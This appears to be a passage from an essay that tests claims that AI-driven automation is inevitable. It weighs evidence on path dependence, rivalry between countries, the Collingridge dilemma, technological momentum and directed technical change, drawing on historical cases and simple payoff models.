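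Cowan believed that another reactor design might have been better if engineers had put as much work into it. This is hard to test because nobody did, and a technology that loses early leaves little evidence of how good it could have become. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well for decades, but Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors had long delays and high costs. The same problem applies to the steam car, which Arthur thinks might have matched the petrol car with equal development.

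The evidence that the early choice mattered is stronger than the evidence that it was wrong. Constraints explain part of the choice. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States already had enrichment plants that it had built for nuclear weapons. Canada and Britain initially chose designs that could run on natural uranium. But the outcome also depended on the US Navy wanting submarines and the US government being in a hurry.

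The choice affected weapons inspections as well as the price of electricity. Operators usually have to shut down a light-water reactor to refuel it, which makes it easier for inspectors to notice if someone removes fuel to extract plutonium for weapons. Operators can refuel some heavy-water reactors while they run. The Navy didn't pick the submarine reactor for this reason, so easier inspection was a lucky side effect.

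In the model, chance decides which technology gets ahead, but in this case a single early customer did so deliberately. Arthur defines "small events" as whatever lies outside an observer's knowledge, so they need not be accidents. A government order can decide the outcome just as well as a coincidence can, and the government can consider the long-term effects first.

### Rare decisive events

Ilija Lichkovski, another critic of the Mechanize founders, makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks that influence over history follows a power law, in which a few people and moments account for most of the effect. His main example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged on 26 September 1983 that an early-warning report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Lichkovski also cites Vasili Arkhipov, who opposed the launch of a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet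 submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. If history depends on such moments, he argues, then small differences multiply as technologies build on each other, and possible histories diverge instead of converging.

The usual reply is that most small events cancel out. They do in the model of A and B if buyers gain nothing from other people's earlier choices and each picks their favourite. After 10,000 buyers, one technology will typically lead by about 100, which gives it 50.5% of the market. The lead keeps growing, but the number of buyers grows much faster, so the shares get closer to equal almost regardless of the order in which people arrived.

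Events cancel out only if nothing amplifies the early ones and no single event is huge compared with the rest. Increasing returns do amplify early events. Lichkovski's power law would undermine the second condition. If one decision can outweigh ten thousand others, the others can't be relied on to cancel it. But he asserts the power law without measuring it for technology.

His examples also don't prove enough to support his argument. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, so we can't be sure that a different report from him would have started a war. Even if it would have, the case shows only that a catastrophe could have stopped technological progress, not that people would have developed different technologies without one. A determinist can easily allow for catastrophes by adding "unless civilisation collapses" to their claim.

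Lichkovski's example of printing is closer to the subject, but it supports the case against path dependence. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, and he says movable type had less effect in China because printers needed type for thousands of characters. That lasting difference in conditions would have had much the same effect whatever small events happened along the way.

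So a rare event doesn't disprove inevitability just because it is dramatic. Rare events most affect the direction of technology when they happen while a choice is still open and increasing returns then reinforce their effects. Stephenson's years on the coal tramways had a more lasting effect on railways than many much bigger events.

### Early and late steering

Path dependence makes a technology easier to steer early than late. It conflicts with the claim that the outcome is fixed from the start, because early events select one of several possible outcomes. Once the market has locked in, that outcome may be inevitable for practical purposes, but only because of what people did earlier.

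In the model, once a technology has locked in, small subsidies and individual protests change nothing, even if the contest began with even odds. People who look at the technology at that point can easily conclude that nothing could ever have changed the outcome.

A determinist can reasonably reply that railways, typewriters, video recorders and nuclear power all arrived, and that path dependence affected only which version people used. None of these cases shows that an early choice prevented a whole capability from appearing. But Barnett and his co-founders also make claims about the design of technologies and the order in which they arrive, and path dependence puts those claims in doubt. If AI systems that replace workers and AI systems that assist workers both improve as more people use them, an early lead for either could matter a great deal.

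People who try to steer a technology early may not yet know what they should change. They can also lock in a bad choice. For example, a government that subsidises one technology too soon may prevent a better one from getting started. These risks are reasons to steer carefully, but they don't make the outcome any more fixed.

To keep the conclusion, a determinist has to appeal instead to constraints, or to competition so strong that anyone who chooses differently soon has to yield.

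## Competition: whether rivals can afford to refuse a technology

The premises about small steps, constraints and entrenchment all leave a society free to decline a technology. If engineers advance in small steps, people can stop after any one of them. Even if physics and cost leave only a few workable next steps, people can take none of them, and they can't be locked into a technology they never adopted. To show that a technology is inevitable, a determinist also has to explain why refusing it is so damaging that nobody can keep doing so. The usual explanation is rivalry. A country without modern weapons may lose a war to one that has them, and a firm that turns down a cheaper process may lose its customers.

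Rivals can force a society to adopt a technology, but how soon they do so varies widely. In the 1630s Japan's rulers banned their subjects from travelling abroad and from building large ocean-going ships. The ban on large ships lasted more than two centuries, but the government lifted it within months after the United States, a stronger rival, sent steam warships to demand trade in 1853. Japan opened its first railway in 1872.

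### From the market to the battlefield

Heilbroner thought the pressure to adopt new technology came from the market, because capitalism left both the development and the spread of technical improvements largely to it. Nobody was in charge, so technology looked like an impersonal force acting on society, and the laissez-faire beliefs of the time discouraged governments from softening its effects. In his later essay describing capitalism as a force field, he relied even more on economics. He argued that a new machine changes costs and prices, and that people who want to make money respond to these changes in broadly similar ways.

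In 1967 he called determinism a problem of a particular historical period, when people had unleashed technical change but had only rudimentary means of guiding it. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology.

A government can provide some of that control within a country. A firm that stops employing children may lose business to firms that still employ them, but a law against child labour binds them all. No government has that authority over countries, so the determinist case is stronger for rivalry between countries than between firms.

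The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed this version in 2015. He thought scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims, and he proposed treating it as a matter of degree. In his typology, a claim is more determinist the more it emphasises technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. A theory can emphasise one much more than the other.

Dafoe then offered a mechanism that could make technology seem autonomous even though people make all the decisions. He called it military-economic adaptationism. It works roughly like this:

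1. Societies differ in their technologies and in the institutions that go with them.
2. Some combinations produce more wealth or military power than others.
3. Societies with those combinations conquer or outcompete the rest, or the rest copy them to avoid that fate.
4. The societies that remain come to resemble each other in whatever affects wealth and power.

This outcome can arise even if nobody wants it. Dafoe treated it as a special case of a wider theory in which societies keep some technologies and drop others for many kinds of reasons. When military and economic competition is weak, those reasons can be local politics, beliefs or tastes. The result then seems to fit the view of social constructivists, who think social groups decide what a technology becomes. The two schools can therefore both be right, under different conditions.

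The most important of these conditions is scale. Determinism fits large regions and long periods better than single cases, because competition needs time and many competitors to eliminate the weaker arrangements. A minister's opinion or a bad harvest can decide whether one country builds a railway within a few years, but such accidents matter less across a continent over a century. The outcome also depends more on each country's decisions when only two or three countries can build something, because there are few competitors to eliminate.

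Drago argues against determinism using the example of large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, which he says never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that produces them. This is evidence against a single fixed course for all societies, but Dafoe's theory would predict it, since the theory is about societies under competitive pressure.

### Two centuries of rivalry and adoption

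In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad tested whether countries adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from each other. They used records of twenty important technologies between 1820 and 2008, including railways, telephones and tractors. For each country and year, they calculated how fast the number of units per person was growing, which gave them more than 80,000 observations. They stopped following a technology once its leading user began to give it up, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams because it had telephones wasn't counted as falling behind.

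The theory starts from the fact that people often resist new technology. Firms that profit from an old technology lobby against its replacement, which consumers want. The government wants support from both groups, but it also wants to survive a challenge from abroad. As a challenge becomes more likely, the government has more reason to back the new technology, and the firms have less reason to fight it because they too depend on the country's defence.

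Milner and Solstad expected challenges to be more likely when countries share power more evenly. They measured each country's share of power, s, by averaging its shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. For n countries, the concentration of power is:

concentration = √[(sum of all s² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

This measure is 0 if every country has an equal share and 1 if one country has everything. If two countries out of 100 each held half, it would be about 0.70. The average in the study was about 0.28.

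When concentration was one standard deviation lower, at 0.24, the use of a technology was expected to grow by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over twenty years, use would about triple at the higher rate and reach about 2.3 times its starting level at the lower one. The effect was larger than those of civil war, war between states or a comparable change towards democracy. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not vice versa.

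The theory implies that the link should be weaker for technologies that don't help a country to withstand a challenge. Milner and Solstad judged televisions and cash machines the least useful for this. When they dropped both from the data, the estimated effect grew by about 20%. They expected an increase, though the test involved only two technologies.

They also examined Sweden, whose parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Private attempts had failed, large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, with Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire eventually fighting Russia, and parliament soon agreed to large public investments. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as minister of finance, compared railways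 to fortifications. Swedes had known for years that railways could move troops, so the change came from a greater sense of danger. By the early 1870s, the government was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, though the statistics are less solid than one would expect from 80,000 observations. All countries share the same global balance of power at any given time, and it shifted only a limited number of times in 188 years, so some other change in the same periods could account for part of the link. The measure of power also includes steel and energy, which depend on technology, but Milner and Solstad got similar results when they left those out.

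The study supports a narrower claim than the determinist needs. It concerns the adoption of existing technologies, and Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the invention of the twenty technologies they studied. Countries also kept adopting technologies when rivalry was weaker. With concentration one standard deviation above average, the same estimate implies growth of about 2.9% a year. So rivalry seems to strongly affect when countries adopt a technology, but the study can't show whether they would ever have refused one permanently.

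Milner and Solstad think that a few dominant powers can coordinate more easily than many roughly equal ones, which suggests that refusing a technology is easier when power is concentrated. They cite research showing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

### A game with two countries

A simple game shows how rivalry can make two countries adopt a technology that both would rather do without. North and South each decide whether to adopt it or refrain. The first number in each cell is the payoff to North and the second is the payoff to South:

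| | South refrains | South adopts |
|---|---|---|
| North refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North adopts | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If South refrains, North gets 4 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If South adopts, North gets 2 by adopting and 0 by refraining. North does better by adopting in both cases, and the same is true of South. So both adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

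Now suppose that any country that adopts the technology can expect a penalty, such as trade sanctions or the loss of an ally. Against a rival that refrains, adopting is worth 4 minus the penalty, so refraining is better once the penalty exceeds 1. Against a rival that adopts, adopting is worth 2 minus the penalty, so refraining is better only once the penalty exceeds 2. The penalty therefore determines which outcomes are Nash equilibria, and so stable:

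| Expected penalty for adopting | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Both adopt |
| Between 1 and 2 | Both refrain, or both adopt |
| More than 2 | Both refrain |

The expected penalty for adopting the technology is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Suppose sanctions would lower a country's payoff by 3. The threat changes nothing if the chance of detection is below one in three, and both countries refrain if it is above two in three. Better inspections can therefore deter adoption as much as harsher sanctions.

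In the middle range, each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With a penalty of 1.5, North should refrain if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that South will refrain. That threshold rises to 80% with a penalty of 1.2 and falls to 20% with a penalty of 1.8. Whether a treaty with modest penalties works can therefore depend on whether the countries trust each other. A government that is told its rival will inevitably adopt the technology has more reason to adopt it too, so believing that adoption is inevitable can help make it happen.

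Restraint can also last without outside penalties if the countries face the same choice every year and can respond to each other. Suppose each refrains for as long as the other does. A country that breaks the arrangement gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year, so it ends up worse off unless it cares very little about the future.

This doesn't work if the first year's lead is decisive, because a country that could disarm its rival within that year would not need to worry about retaliation. So it matters that Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages.

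Many important technologies have taken longer to have an effect. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that the deepest military effects probably come from general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, although theories of military innovation tend to concentrate on specific weapons. Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. A country that started a few years late had time to catch up. When a technology spreads this slowly, rival countries can wait and see before adopting it, even if it eventually becomes very important.

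People disagree about the payoffs. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring enormous benefits, so they would presumably assign a higher payoff to both countries adopting than to both refraining. In that case there is no dilemma, and each country would want to adopt the technology even without a rival. Other people think an advanced technology could endanger the country that builds it. If that danger reduces the payoff for adopting alone from 4 to 2.5, joint restraint becomes stable without any penalty, although joint adoption is still stable too. People who disagree about whether rivals can cooperate may therefore often be disagreeing about how dangerous or useful the technology is.

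### The test by substitutes

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can hold back a technology if it has a good substitute, but not if its capabilities are unique. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, which coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams can replace at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons are far more powerful than any conventional alternative, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

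The game supports their reasoning. Suppose a good substitute raises the payoff for refraining alone from 0 to 1.9 and lowers the payoff for adopting alone from 4 to 3.1. Any penalty above 0.1 is then enough to make both countries refrain. Without the substitute, the penalty had to be more than 2.

There is some evidence for this within nuclear power. Batteries and diesel engines are poor substitutes for a reactor in a submarine that has to stay underwater for months, and the major navies have kept their reactors. France, which had little oil or gas of its own, built dozens of nuclear reactors after oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s.

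But power stations and bombs are only one pair of technologies, and they differ in other ways. Governments built the first bombs in secret, whereas power companies had to win over customers, investors and neighbours. The comparison also confuses the claim that some country will build a unique weapon with the claim that every rival has to. The first is much easier to defend than the second, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them.

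People can also create substitutes, as in Drago's example of renewable energy. Under this test, coal would have looked impossible to give up in 1970. Barnett and colleagues treat the available substitutes as fixed and infer from them what people can refuse. But people who want to steer a technology may have reason to start developing a substitute if none exists.

### A version that evidence could refute

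Drago's charge that the claim is unfalsifiable holds if people decide how important a technology is only after seeing whether somebody built it. The remedy is to make the judgement beforehand and set a deadline. One version that evidence could refute is this:

*Suppose engineers know how to build a technology and at least two rival countries can afford it. Suppose also that independent experts judge, before anyone has built it, that within ten years it would give its owner a large economic or military advantage that no substitute could match. Then at least one of those countries will have a working version within 25 years.*

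The figures of ten and 25 years are arbitrary, but any fixed figures would do. The claim fails if a substantial share of the technologies that meet these conditions don't exist after 25 years. Barnett and colleagues claim only a first approximation, which a single exception wouldn't refute, so they would need to state how many exceptions they accept. The test also needs a comparison group of technologies with good substitutes. If countries refuse these no more often than technologies without good substitutes, then substitutes don't explain why countries refuse some technologies and not others.

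Historians could try this on past cases using assessments that military planners and engineers wrote at the time. They would need to start from lists of proposed technologies, because a list of existing technologies leaves out everything that people refused. They would also need to decide which cases to include before looking at the results. *No True Scotland* argues for a permissive rule for including cases, but few premodern societies left the necessary documents, so most usable cases would be from the last 150 years or so.

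Human cloning would not count for or against the restricted claim, because a clone takes about twenty years to grow up and so can't give a country a large advantage within ten, however talented the clone might be. This makes Barnett and colleagues' treatment of cloning more reasonable, but it also shows how little the claim covers. Electricity would probably not have met the conditions either, because its effects took so long to appear.

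Even if the claim passed every test, it would show only that somebody will build a certain kind of technology. It would not settle the order in which technologies are invented or how they are designed.

### Determinists who still want to steer

Keller Scholl, the self-described technodeterminist who wrote *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts that incentives usually determine the outcome in the long run, but disagrees about what follows from this. The Amish, for example, still live without much modern technology, whereas in feudal times a stronger neighbour would have conquered a less efficient society. The example has an obvious weakness, because the Amish are protected by their country's army, and the United States could not rely on someone else in the same way. But it shows that the penalty for abstaining depends on political arrangements, which people can change.

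Scholl also argues that speeding up a technology leaves society less time to adapt, which increases every risk of the transition. If the payoffs in the game are yearly, two countries that both refrain for ten years before adopting will each end up 10 better off than if they had adopted at once, even though adoption was inevitable. This assumes that joint restraint is better while it lasts, which Scholl doesn't take for granted. Delaying self-driving cars, for instance, would mean more deaths. Scholl opposes a unilateral halt to American AI progress, but thinks that people who speed up a technology are responsible for doing so and should argue that the speed is worth the risk.

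Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects to a different part of the argument. He accepts that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but he thinks it is learning to act more intentionally over the long term. A civilisation that could act as one agent could choose its path through the possible technologies. In practice, he expects a race between people building tools to coordinate and empower humans and people trying to make human labour worthless.

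Kulveit asserts this trend without measuring it. The growth in permanent international organisations, from hardly any before the 1860s to hundreds now, gives it some support. But an organisation that sets postal rates is weak evidence that countries could jointly refuse a powerful weapon, and the ability to coordinate may grow more slowly than the technologies that make it necessary.

Still, Kulveit's objection shows that the determinist argument assumes rivals will always be as bad at cooperating as they are now. Rivals could get better at cooperating without humanity becoming a single agent. In the game with sanctions of 3, both countries adopt the technology when inspectors catch 30% of violations, but both refrain once inspectors can catch 70%.

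## Timing: when a developing technology can still be changed

Rivals who agree to change a technology still have to decide when to act. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but by the time they are known, "control has become costly and slow". Writers now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

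### Knowledge and power

The dilemma is that people may be able to change a technology but not know which change to make, or may know what is wrong with it but be unable to get anyone to fix it.

Lead in petrol, one of Collingridge's own cases, involved both problems. American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Scientists knew that large doses of lead were poisonous, but not what small amounts in the air would do to millions of people. By the time they had good evidence of harm, oil companies had built refineries and carmakers had designed engines around leaded fuel. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. The last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

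Waiting doesn't guarantee that people will learn a technology's effects. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) recounts that a few experts can dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe did with lead in the 1930s. Officials used his findings to set a limit for safe exposure, which turned out to be wrong. The industry that sold the lead additive paid for much of his work. Collingridge thought that unequal funding and official secrecy also make it harder to discover experts' mistakes. A government can therefore learn sooner by paying for rival researchers while the technology is still easy to change.

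### How a system gains momentum

The problem of power gets worse as more people come to depend on a technology. Path dependence explains part of this, since it becomes harder to win users away from an established technology as its lead grows. The historian Thomas Hughes described a broader process, technological momentum, in which the money, skills and institutions behind a large system tend to keep it growing in the same direction. In his view, society mostly shapes a system while it is young, and the system shapes society more as it matures.

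Hughes's main evidence came from electric power. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes 1991) compares London with Chicago in the early twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with several large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers, which used ten different frequencies and dozens of voltages. British engineers and equipment were good, so Hughes looked for the cause in Parliament. From 1882 it passed laws that kept suppliers within local authority borders, some of which dated from the Middle Ages. The local authorities couldn't regulate or buy a system that extended beyond their borders.

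This is good evidence that politics can shape a young technology, because engineers in both cities could use much the same machines. But London's arrangement didn't last. In 1926 Parliament set up a national board to build a grid with a common frequency. A determinist could call this convergence on the efficient design, but the delay did harm. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), an essay on Hughes's book *Networks of Power*, reports that the fragmented supply held back London's industry while Chicago's output grew rapidly.

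American power companies show how momentum builds up. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, trace much of it to small improvements in steam turbines. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main power company, installed a 5-megawatt turbine in 1905. By 1965 companies were buying 1,000-megawatt turbines. Larger turbines made electricity cheaper, and the household price fell from about $5.44 per kilowatt-hour in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 dollars. People used more electricity as it got cheaper, which justified still larger power stations. Banks profited from lending to the companies, manufacturers profited from supplying them, and universities created degree courses to train their engineers.

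Regulation added to the momentum. Insull argued for it as early as 1898, because government supervision would reassure investors and keep cities from taking over the companies. State regulators then gave the companies an almost guaranteed income, and had too few resources to challenge the companies' lawyers and consultants. So an early attempt to control a technology can entrench it further.

The companies began to lose momentum in the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers could no longer make turbines more efficient without making them unreliable, and the largest machines had frequent faults. Fuel prices jumped in 1973. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, part of which made power companies buy electricity from small independent producers. Few people expected much from this provision, but factories began to sell electricity that they generated alongside steam for their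 own use. The law also encouraged work on wind and solar power. By the 1980s, influential regulators and legislators wanted more competition.

Hughes thought that even strong momentum could change through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion". *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, later extended his account to mature systems. The 1978 law would probably have achieved much less in 1960, when the companies were still getting more efficient. So if a technology runs into trouble, people may get another chance to steer it, decades after the first.

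Momentum is a looser idea than increasing returns, and it is easy to use circularly. If a reform fails, someone can always say the system had too much momentum. A fair test would measure momentum beforehand, for example by the value of equipment that companies haven't yet paid off, and check whether reforms fail more often where momentum is high. Hughes relied on detailed case histories instead.

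### Choosing when to act

An example with invented numbers shows why the best time to act can be neither the earliest nor the latest. Suppose a technology has a flaw, and correcting it is worth 100. People get one attempt, and they pay for it whether or not they choose the right correction. The longer they wait, the more they know, but the more it costs to make a change:

| Year | Chance of choosing the right correction | Cost of the attempt | Expected net gain |
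|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 60% | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 90% | 80 | 10 |

In year 5, for instance, a 60% chance of gaining 100 is worth 60, or 40 after subtracting the cost of 20. Acting in year 1 costs little, but people usually choose the wrong action. By year 10 they nearly always know what to do, but doing it costs almost as much as it is worth.

Now suppose engineers choose a more flexible design at the start, which keeps the cost in year 10 down to 30. Waiting until then becomes the best choice, because it yields 90 − 30 = 60. The best choice without the flexible design yields 40, so the design is worth having if it costs less than 60 − 40 = 20 extra.

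They could also try to learn faster. If spending 10 on research in year 1 raises the chance of being right in year 5 from 60% to 80%, acting in year 5 yields 80 − 20 − 10 = 50.

These figures leave out any harm the flaw does in the meantime. Suppose this harm reduces the value of a correction to 80 in year 5 and 60 in year 10. Then acting in year 5 yields 28, while waiting until year 10 yields 24 even with the flexible design. Flexibility is a good reason to wait only if the harm builds up slowly.

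### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge didn't think people could predict a technology's effects well enough to escape the dilemma. He advised them to choose technologies they could correct quickly and cheaply if the choice turned out to be wrong. That means keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs when the cost of a correction is unknown, and looking for designs that still perform reasonably well after a mistake. He also wanted people to keep monitoring a technology after it was established.

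His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Collingridge also described how energy planners can get trapped in what he called a hedging circle. They fear shortages, so they forecast high demand and build large power stations. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful. This seems to confirm the forecast, so the planners never find out whether people would have managed with less.

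Breaking the circle can be very expensive. According to Hirsh and Sovacool, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1920 to 1973, but by only about 2.4% a year over the next three decades. A company that planned ten years ahead at the old rate would have built for a 97% rise in demand, when the actual rise was about 27%. A company that adds 100 megawatts at a time can stop after any new plant, but one that is halfway through building a 1,000-megawatt station has to finish it or write off what it has spent.

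Collingridge accepted, though, that flexibility could mean giving up economies of scale. Larger turbines helped make American electricity cheaper for decades, so a company that insisted on small ones in 1930 would have charged its customers more. His advice is most useful when people are very unsure about future demand or harm, and less so when they have good reason to expect the large version to work.

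### Small steps as an aid to control

Collingridge drew on the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers make limited changes and compare the results with what they expected. He thought people who redesign a whole society at once can't tell which change caused which result, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

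Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials usually compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the existing one, and that this is a sensible way to decide. The groups affected by a policy push back and adjust to each other, which prevents some of the worst mistakes of central planning. He also pointed out that many small changes can add up to a large one.

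Popper and Lindblom were writing about politics, but their reasoning implies that small steps, the determinist's first premise, make technology easier to steer. If technologies improve in small steps, people can see the effects of each step before they take the next one. They can stop or go back without losing much, whereas a single leap might commit them before they have seen its effects.

Correcting a technology step by step works only if the effects of each step show up quickly. If companies take one step a year and the harm from each takes five years to appear, they will have taken five more steps before anyone learns about the harm from the first. Making each step half as large doesn't help if companies respond by taking steps twice as often.

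People also have to be able to reverse the steps. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, stay in the atmosphere for decades and damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A company can stop making them within a few years, but it can't take back the gas its customers have already released.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for the combined effect of many small contributions. One car makes almost no difference to a city's air, so a driver who checks whether a trip made the smog worse learns nothing useful. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed around 1950 that exhaust fumes contributed to the smog in Los Angeles, but by then the city already depended on cars.

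Regulators can similarly miss a large increase in risk if they compare each new version only with the last one. If they approve anything that is at most 2% riskier than its predecessor, the risk could double after 35 approvals. They could prevent this by comparing every version with the original.

Something similar can happen in medicine. In 2005 American regulators allowed DePuy to sell a metal hip joint without clinical trials because it resembled devices already on the market. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after it failed unusually often. By then, surgeons worldwide had implanted about 93,000 of the company's hips of this type. Each device in a series may differ only slightly from the one before, but the last can still be very different from any that doctors have tested properly.

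A law can also stop applying to a technology as it changes in small steps. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson notes that researchers easily avoided clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research because small advances took their work outside the legal definitions.

Small steps don't by themselves make a technology easy or hard to control, so gradual progress in AI isn't enough to justify either reassurance or alarm. Gradual change helps most when the people who make each change also suffer its effects soon afterwards. A factory manager who adjusts a machine and spoils a batch will notice that day. When the harm is delayed or falls on strangers, small steps can make a technology harder to control, because nobody sees a good reason to object to any one of them.

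### What the remedy leaves out

Genus and Stirling think researchers cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. Genus and Stirling largely support those remedies, but they say that urgent problems such as climate change raise serious questions about his preference for small steps. A country that cuts its emissions by 2% a year, for example, takes about 34 years to halve them. Genus and Stirling add that small steps can sometimes add up to radical change, though they admit that this doesn't fully resolve the tension between urgency and small steps.

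They also criticise him for saying too little about who should make the decisions. Collingridge wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto, but he didn't explain how to decide which groups a technology affects, or how to give the weaker ones real influence. Vetoes could also make the dilemma worse. A veto may stop a company from rushing into a mistake, but it would also let the company block the correction of a harmful product it already sells.

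### How often late control works

Collingridge based his dilemma mainly on the experience of the 1960s and 1970s. Parson's review of the following decades, which focuses on environmental, health and safety risks, suggests that the dilemma is real but less severe than it sounds. He asks separately whether people understood a risk and whether they had the means to control it.

People can often understand the risks of a new technology before they understand the technology itself. A new kind of engine that burns a familiar fuel will release mostly familiar pollutants, so regulators don't have to wait until millions of engines are running to find out what those pollutants do. Parson thinks most of the major regulatory successes were of this kind.

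Control can also get easier with time. Parson observes that people who want stricter rules often fail in their first attempt or two, but that their case gets stronger as the harm grows and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. According to figures he cites, tighter controls cut estimated annual deaths from pollution by American coal-fired power stations from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, even though coal-fired power was more than a century old by then. But the controls changed how power stations burned coal, which is much easier than getting a country to give it up.

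Nuclear power is a harder case for Collingridge, who considered it the clearest example of his dilemma. Parson calls its operating record a remarkable success. He cites estimates of no deaths from radiation after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about 4,000 early deaths from cancer after the 1986 accident at Chernobyl. Engineers couldn't calculate all the risks, but they could add several layers of protection at a small number of sites with trained staff. These protections address the worry about accidents better than the worry about inflexibility, since a safe reactor can still be very expensive to abandon. Parson also warns that the United States and some other countries have no sound way to dispose of the most dangerous waste.

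Control was slower and more contentious when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons in the 1970s. Parson also expects difficulty when the risk depends on how people choose to use a technology, or when a single name, such as AI or nanotechnology, covers many different activities. For such technologies, he suggests that governments act earlier, on weaker evidence, and write rules that they can later tighten or loosen.

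Parson's review compares selected cases but doesn't measure how the chance of controlling a technology changes as it gets older. That would require a list of attempted controls, including failures, with the date of each and an estimate of how much people had already invested. Parson also admits that the successes he describes depended partly on the environment withstanding the delay. If the damage had become irreversible before the rules were strong enough, easier control wouldn't have helped.

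## Redirection: cases where policy changed what was invented

Late controls often succeed because engineers have found cheaper ways to reduce the harm, and governments can influence whether engineers look for them. Prices, market size, subsidies and rules influence what people invent, an effect called directed technical change. The economist John Hicks described part of this effect in 1932, arguing that people try to invent ways to save on whatever has become expensive.

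*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cites research on air conditioners. While energy prices were stable, manufacturers' innovations made the machines cheaper to buy. After oil prices jumped, manufacturers made them more energy-efficient. Both kinds of improvement were possible, and the price of energy influenced which one engineers worked on.

### Why an early lead feeds itself

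Acemoglu and colleagues built a model with two kinds of technology, clean and dirty. Scientists choose which kind to improve and go wherever they expect to earn more. Three forces affect the choice:

payoff to clean research ÷ payoff to dirty research = price effect × market-size effect × knowledge effect

The price effect favours the technology whose output sells for more because it is scarcer. The market-size effect favours the technology that more people work with, because its inventors can sell more machines. The knowledge effect favours the more advanced technology, because inventors build on what already exists.

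The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty products. An elasticity of 3 means that when the clean product gets 1% cheaper relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty use rises by about 3%.

Suppose the elasticity is 3 and the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one. With the values that Acemoglu and colleagues use elsewhere in the model, the price effect is 2, the market-size effect is about 0.4 and the knowledge effect is 0.5. Their product is about 0.4, so a scientist who works on clean technology can expect to earn only 40% of what a colleague earns from dirty technology. All scientists therefore work on dirty technology, which gets further ahead and becomes even more attractive.

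A government can break this cycle by subsidising clean research. In the example, the subsidy must at first raise the payoff from that research by about 150%, but about 35% is enough once the clean technology is 80% as productive as the dirty one. After the clean technology catches up, scientists keep improving it without a subsidy, because the same cycle now favours it.

### What "temporary" depends on

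Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a temporary policy can redirect research permanently and prevent an environmental disaster, but only if clean and dirty products are good enough substitutes. With their assumptions about the economy, the elasticity has to be at least 1.5:

| Elasticity of substitution | Result of a temporary subsidy for clean research |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Research goes back to both technologies when the subsidy ends |
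| Between 1 and 1.5 | Research stays clean, but dirty production keeps growing |
| 1.5 or more | Research stays clean, and dirty production stops growing in the long run |

In the middle row, better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, which increases its use of the dirty product too. If the elasticity is 1.2 and clean technology improves by 2% a year, dirty production still grows by about 0.4% a year, so the government has to intervene permanently.

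Acemoglu and colleagues assumed values of 3 and 10 for the elasticity rather than measuring it, reasoning that electricity from wind or sunlight does the same job as electricity from coal if people can store and transport it. They also assumed that progress in dirty technology doesn't directly help clean technology, though some spillover between them wouldn't change the main results.

Even a temporary policy can last a long time. With an elasticity of 10, clean products make up 90% of production within 30 years under the best policy. With an elasticity of 3 and a fairly high weight on present consumption, the best policy includes a carbon tax that rises for more than 185 years.

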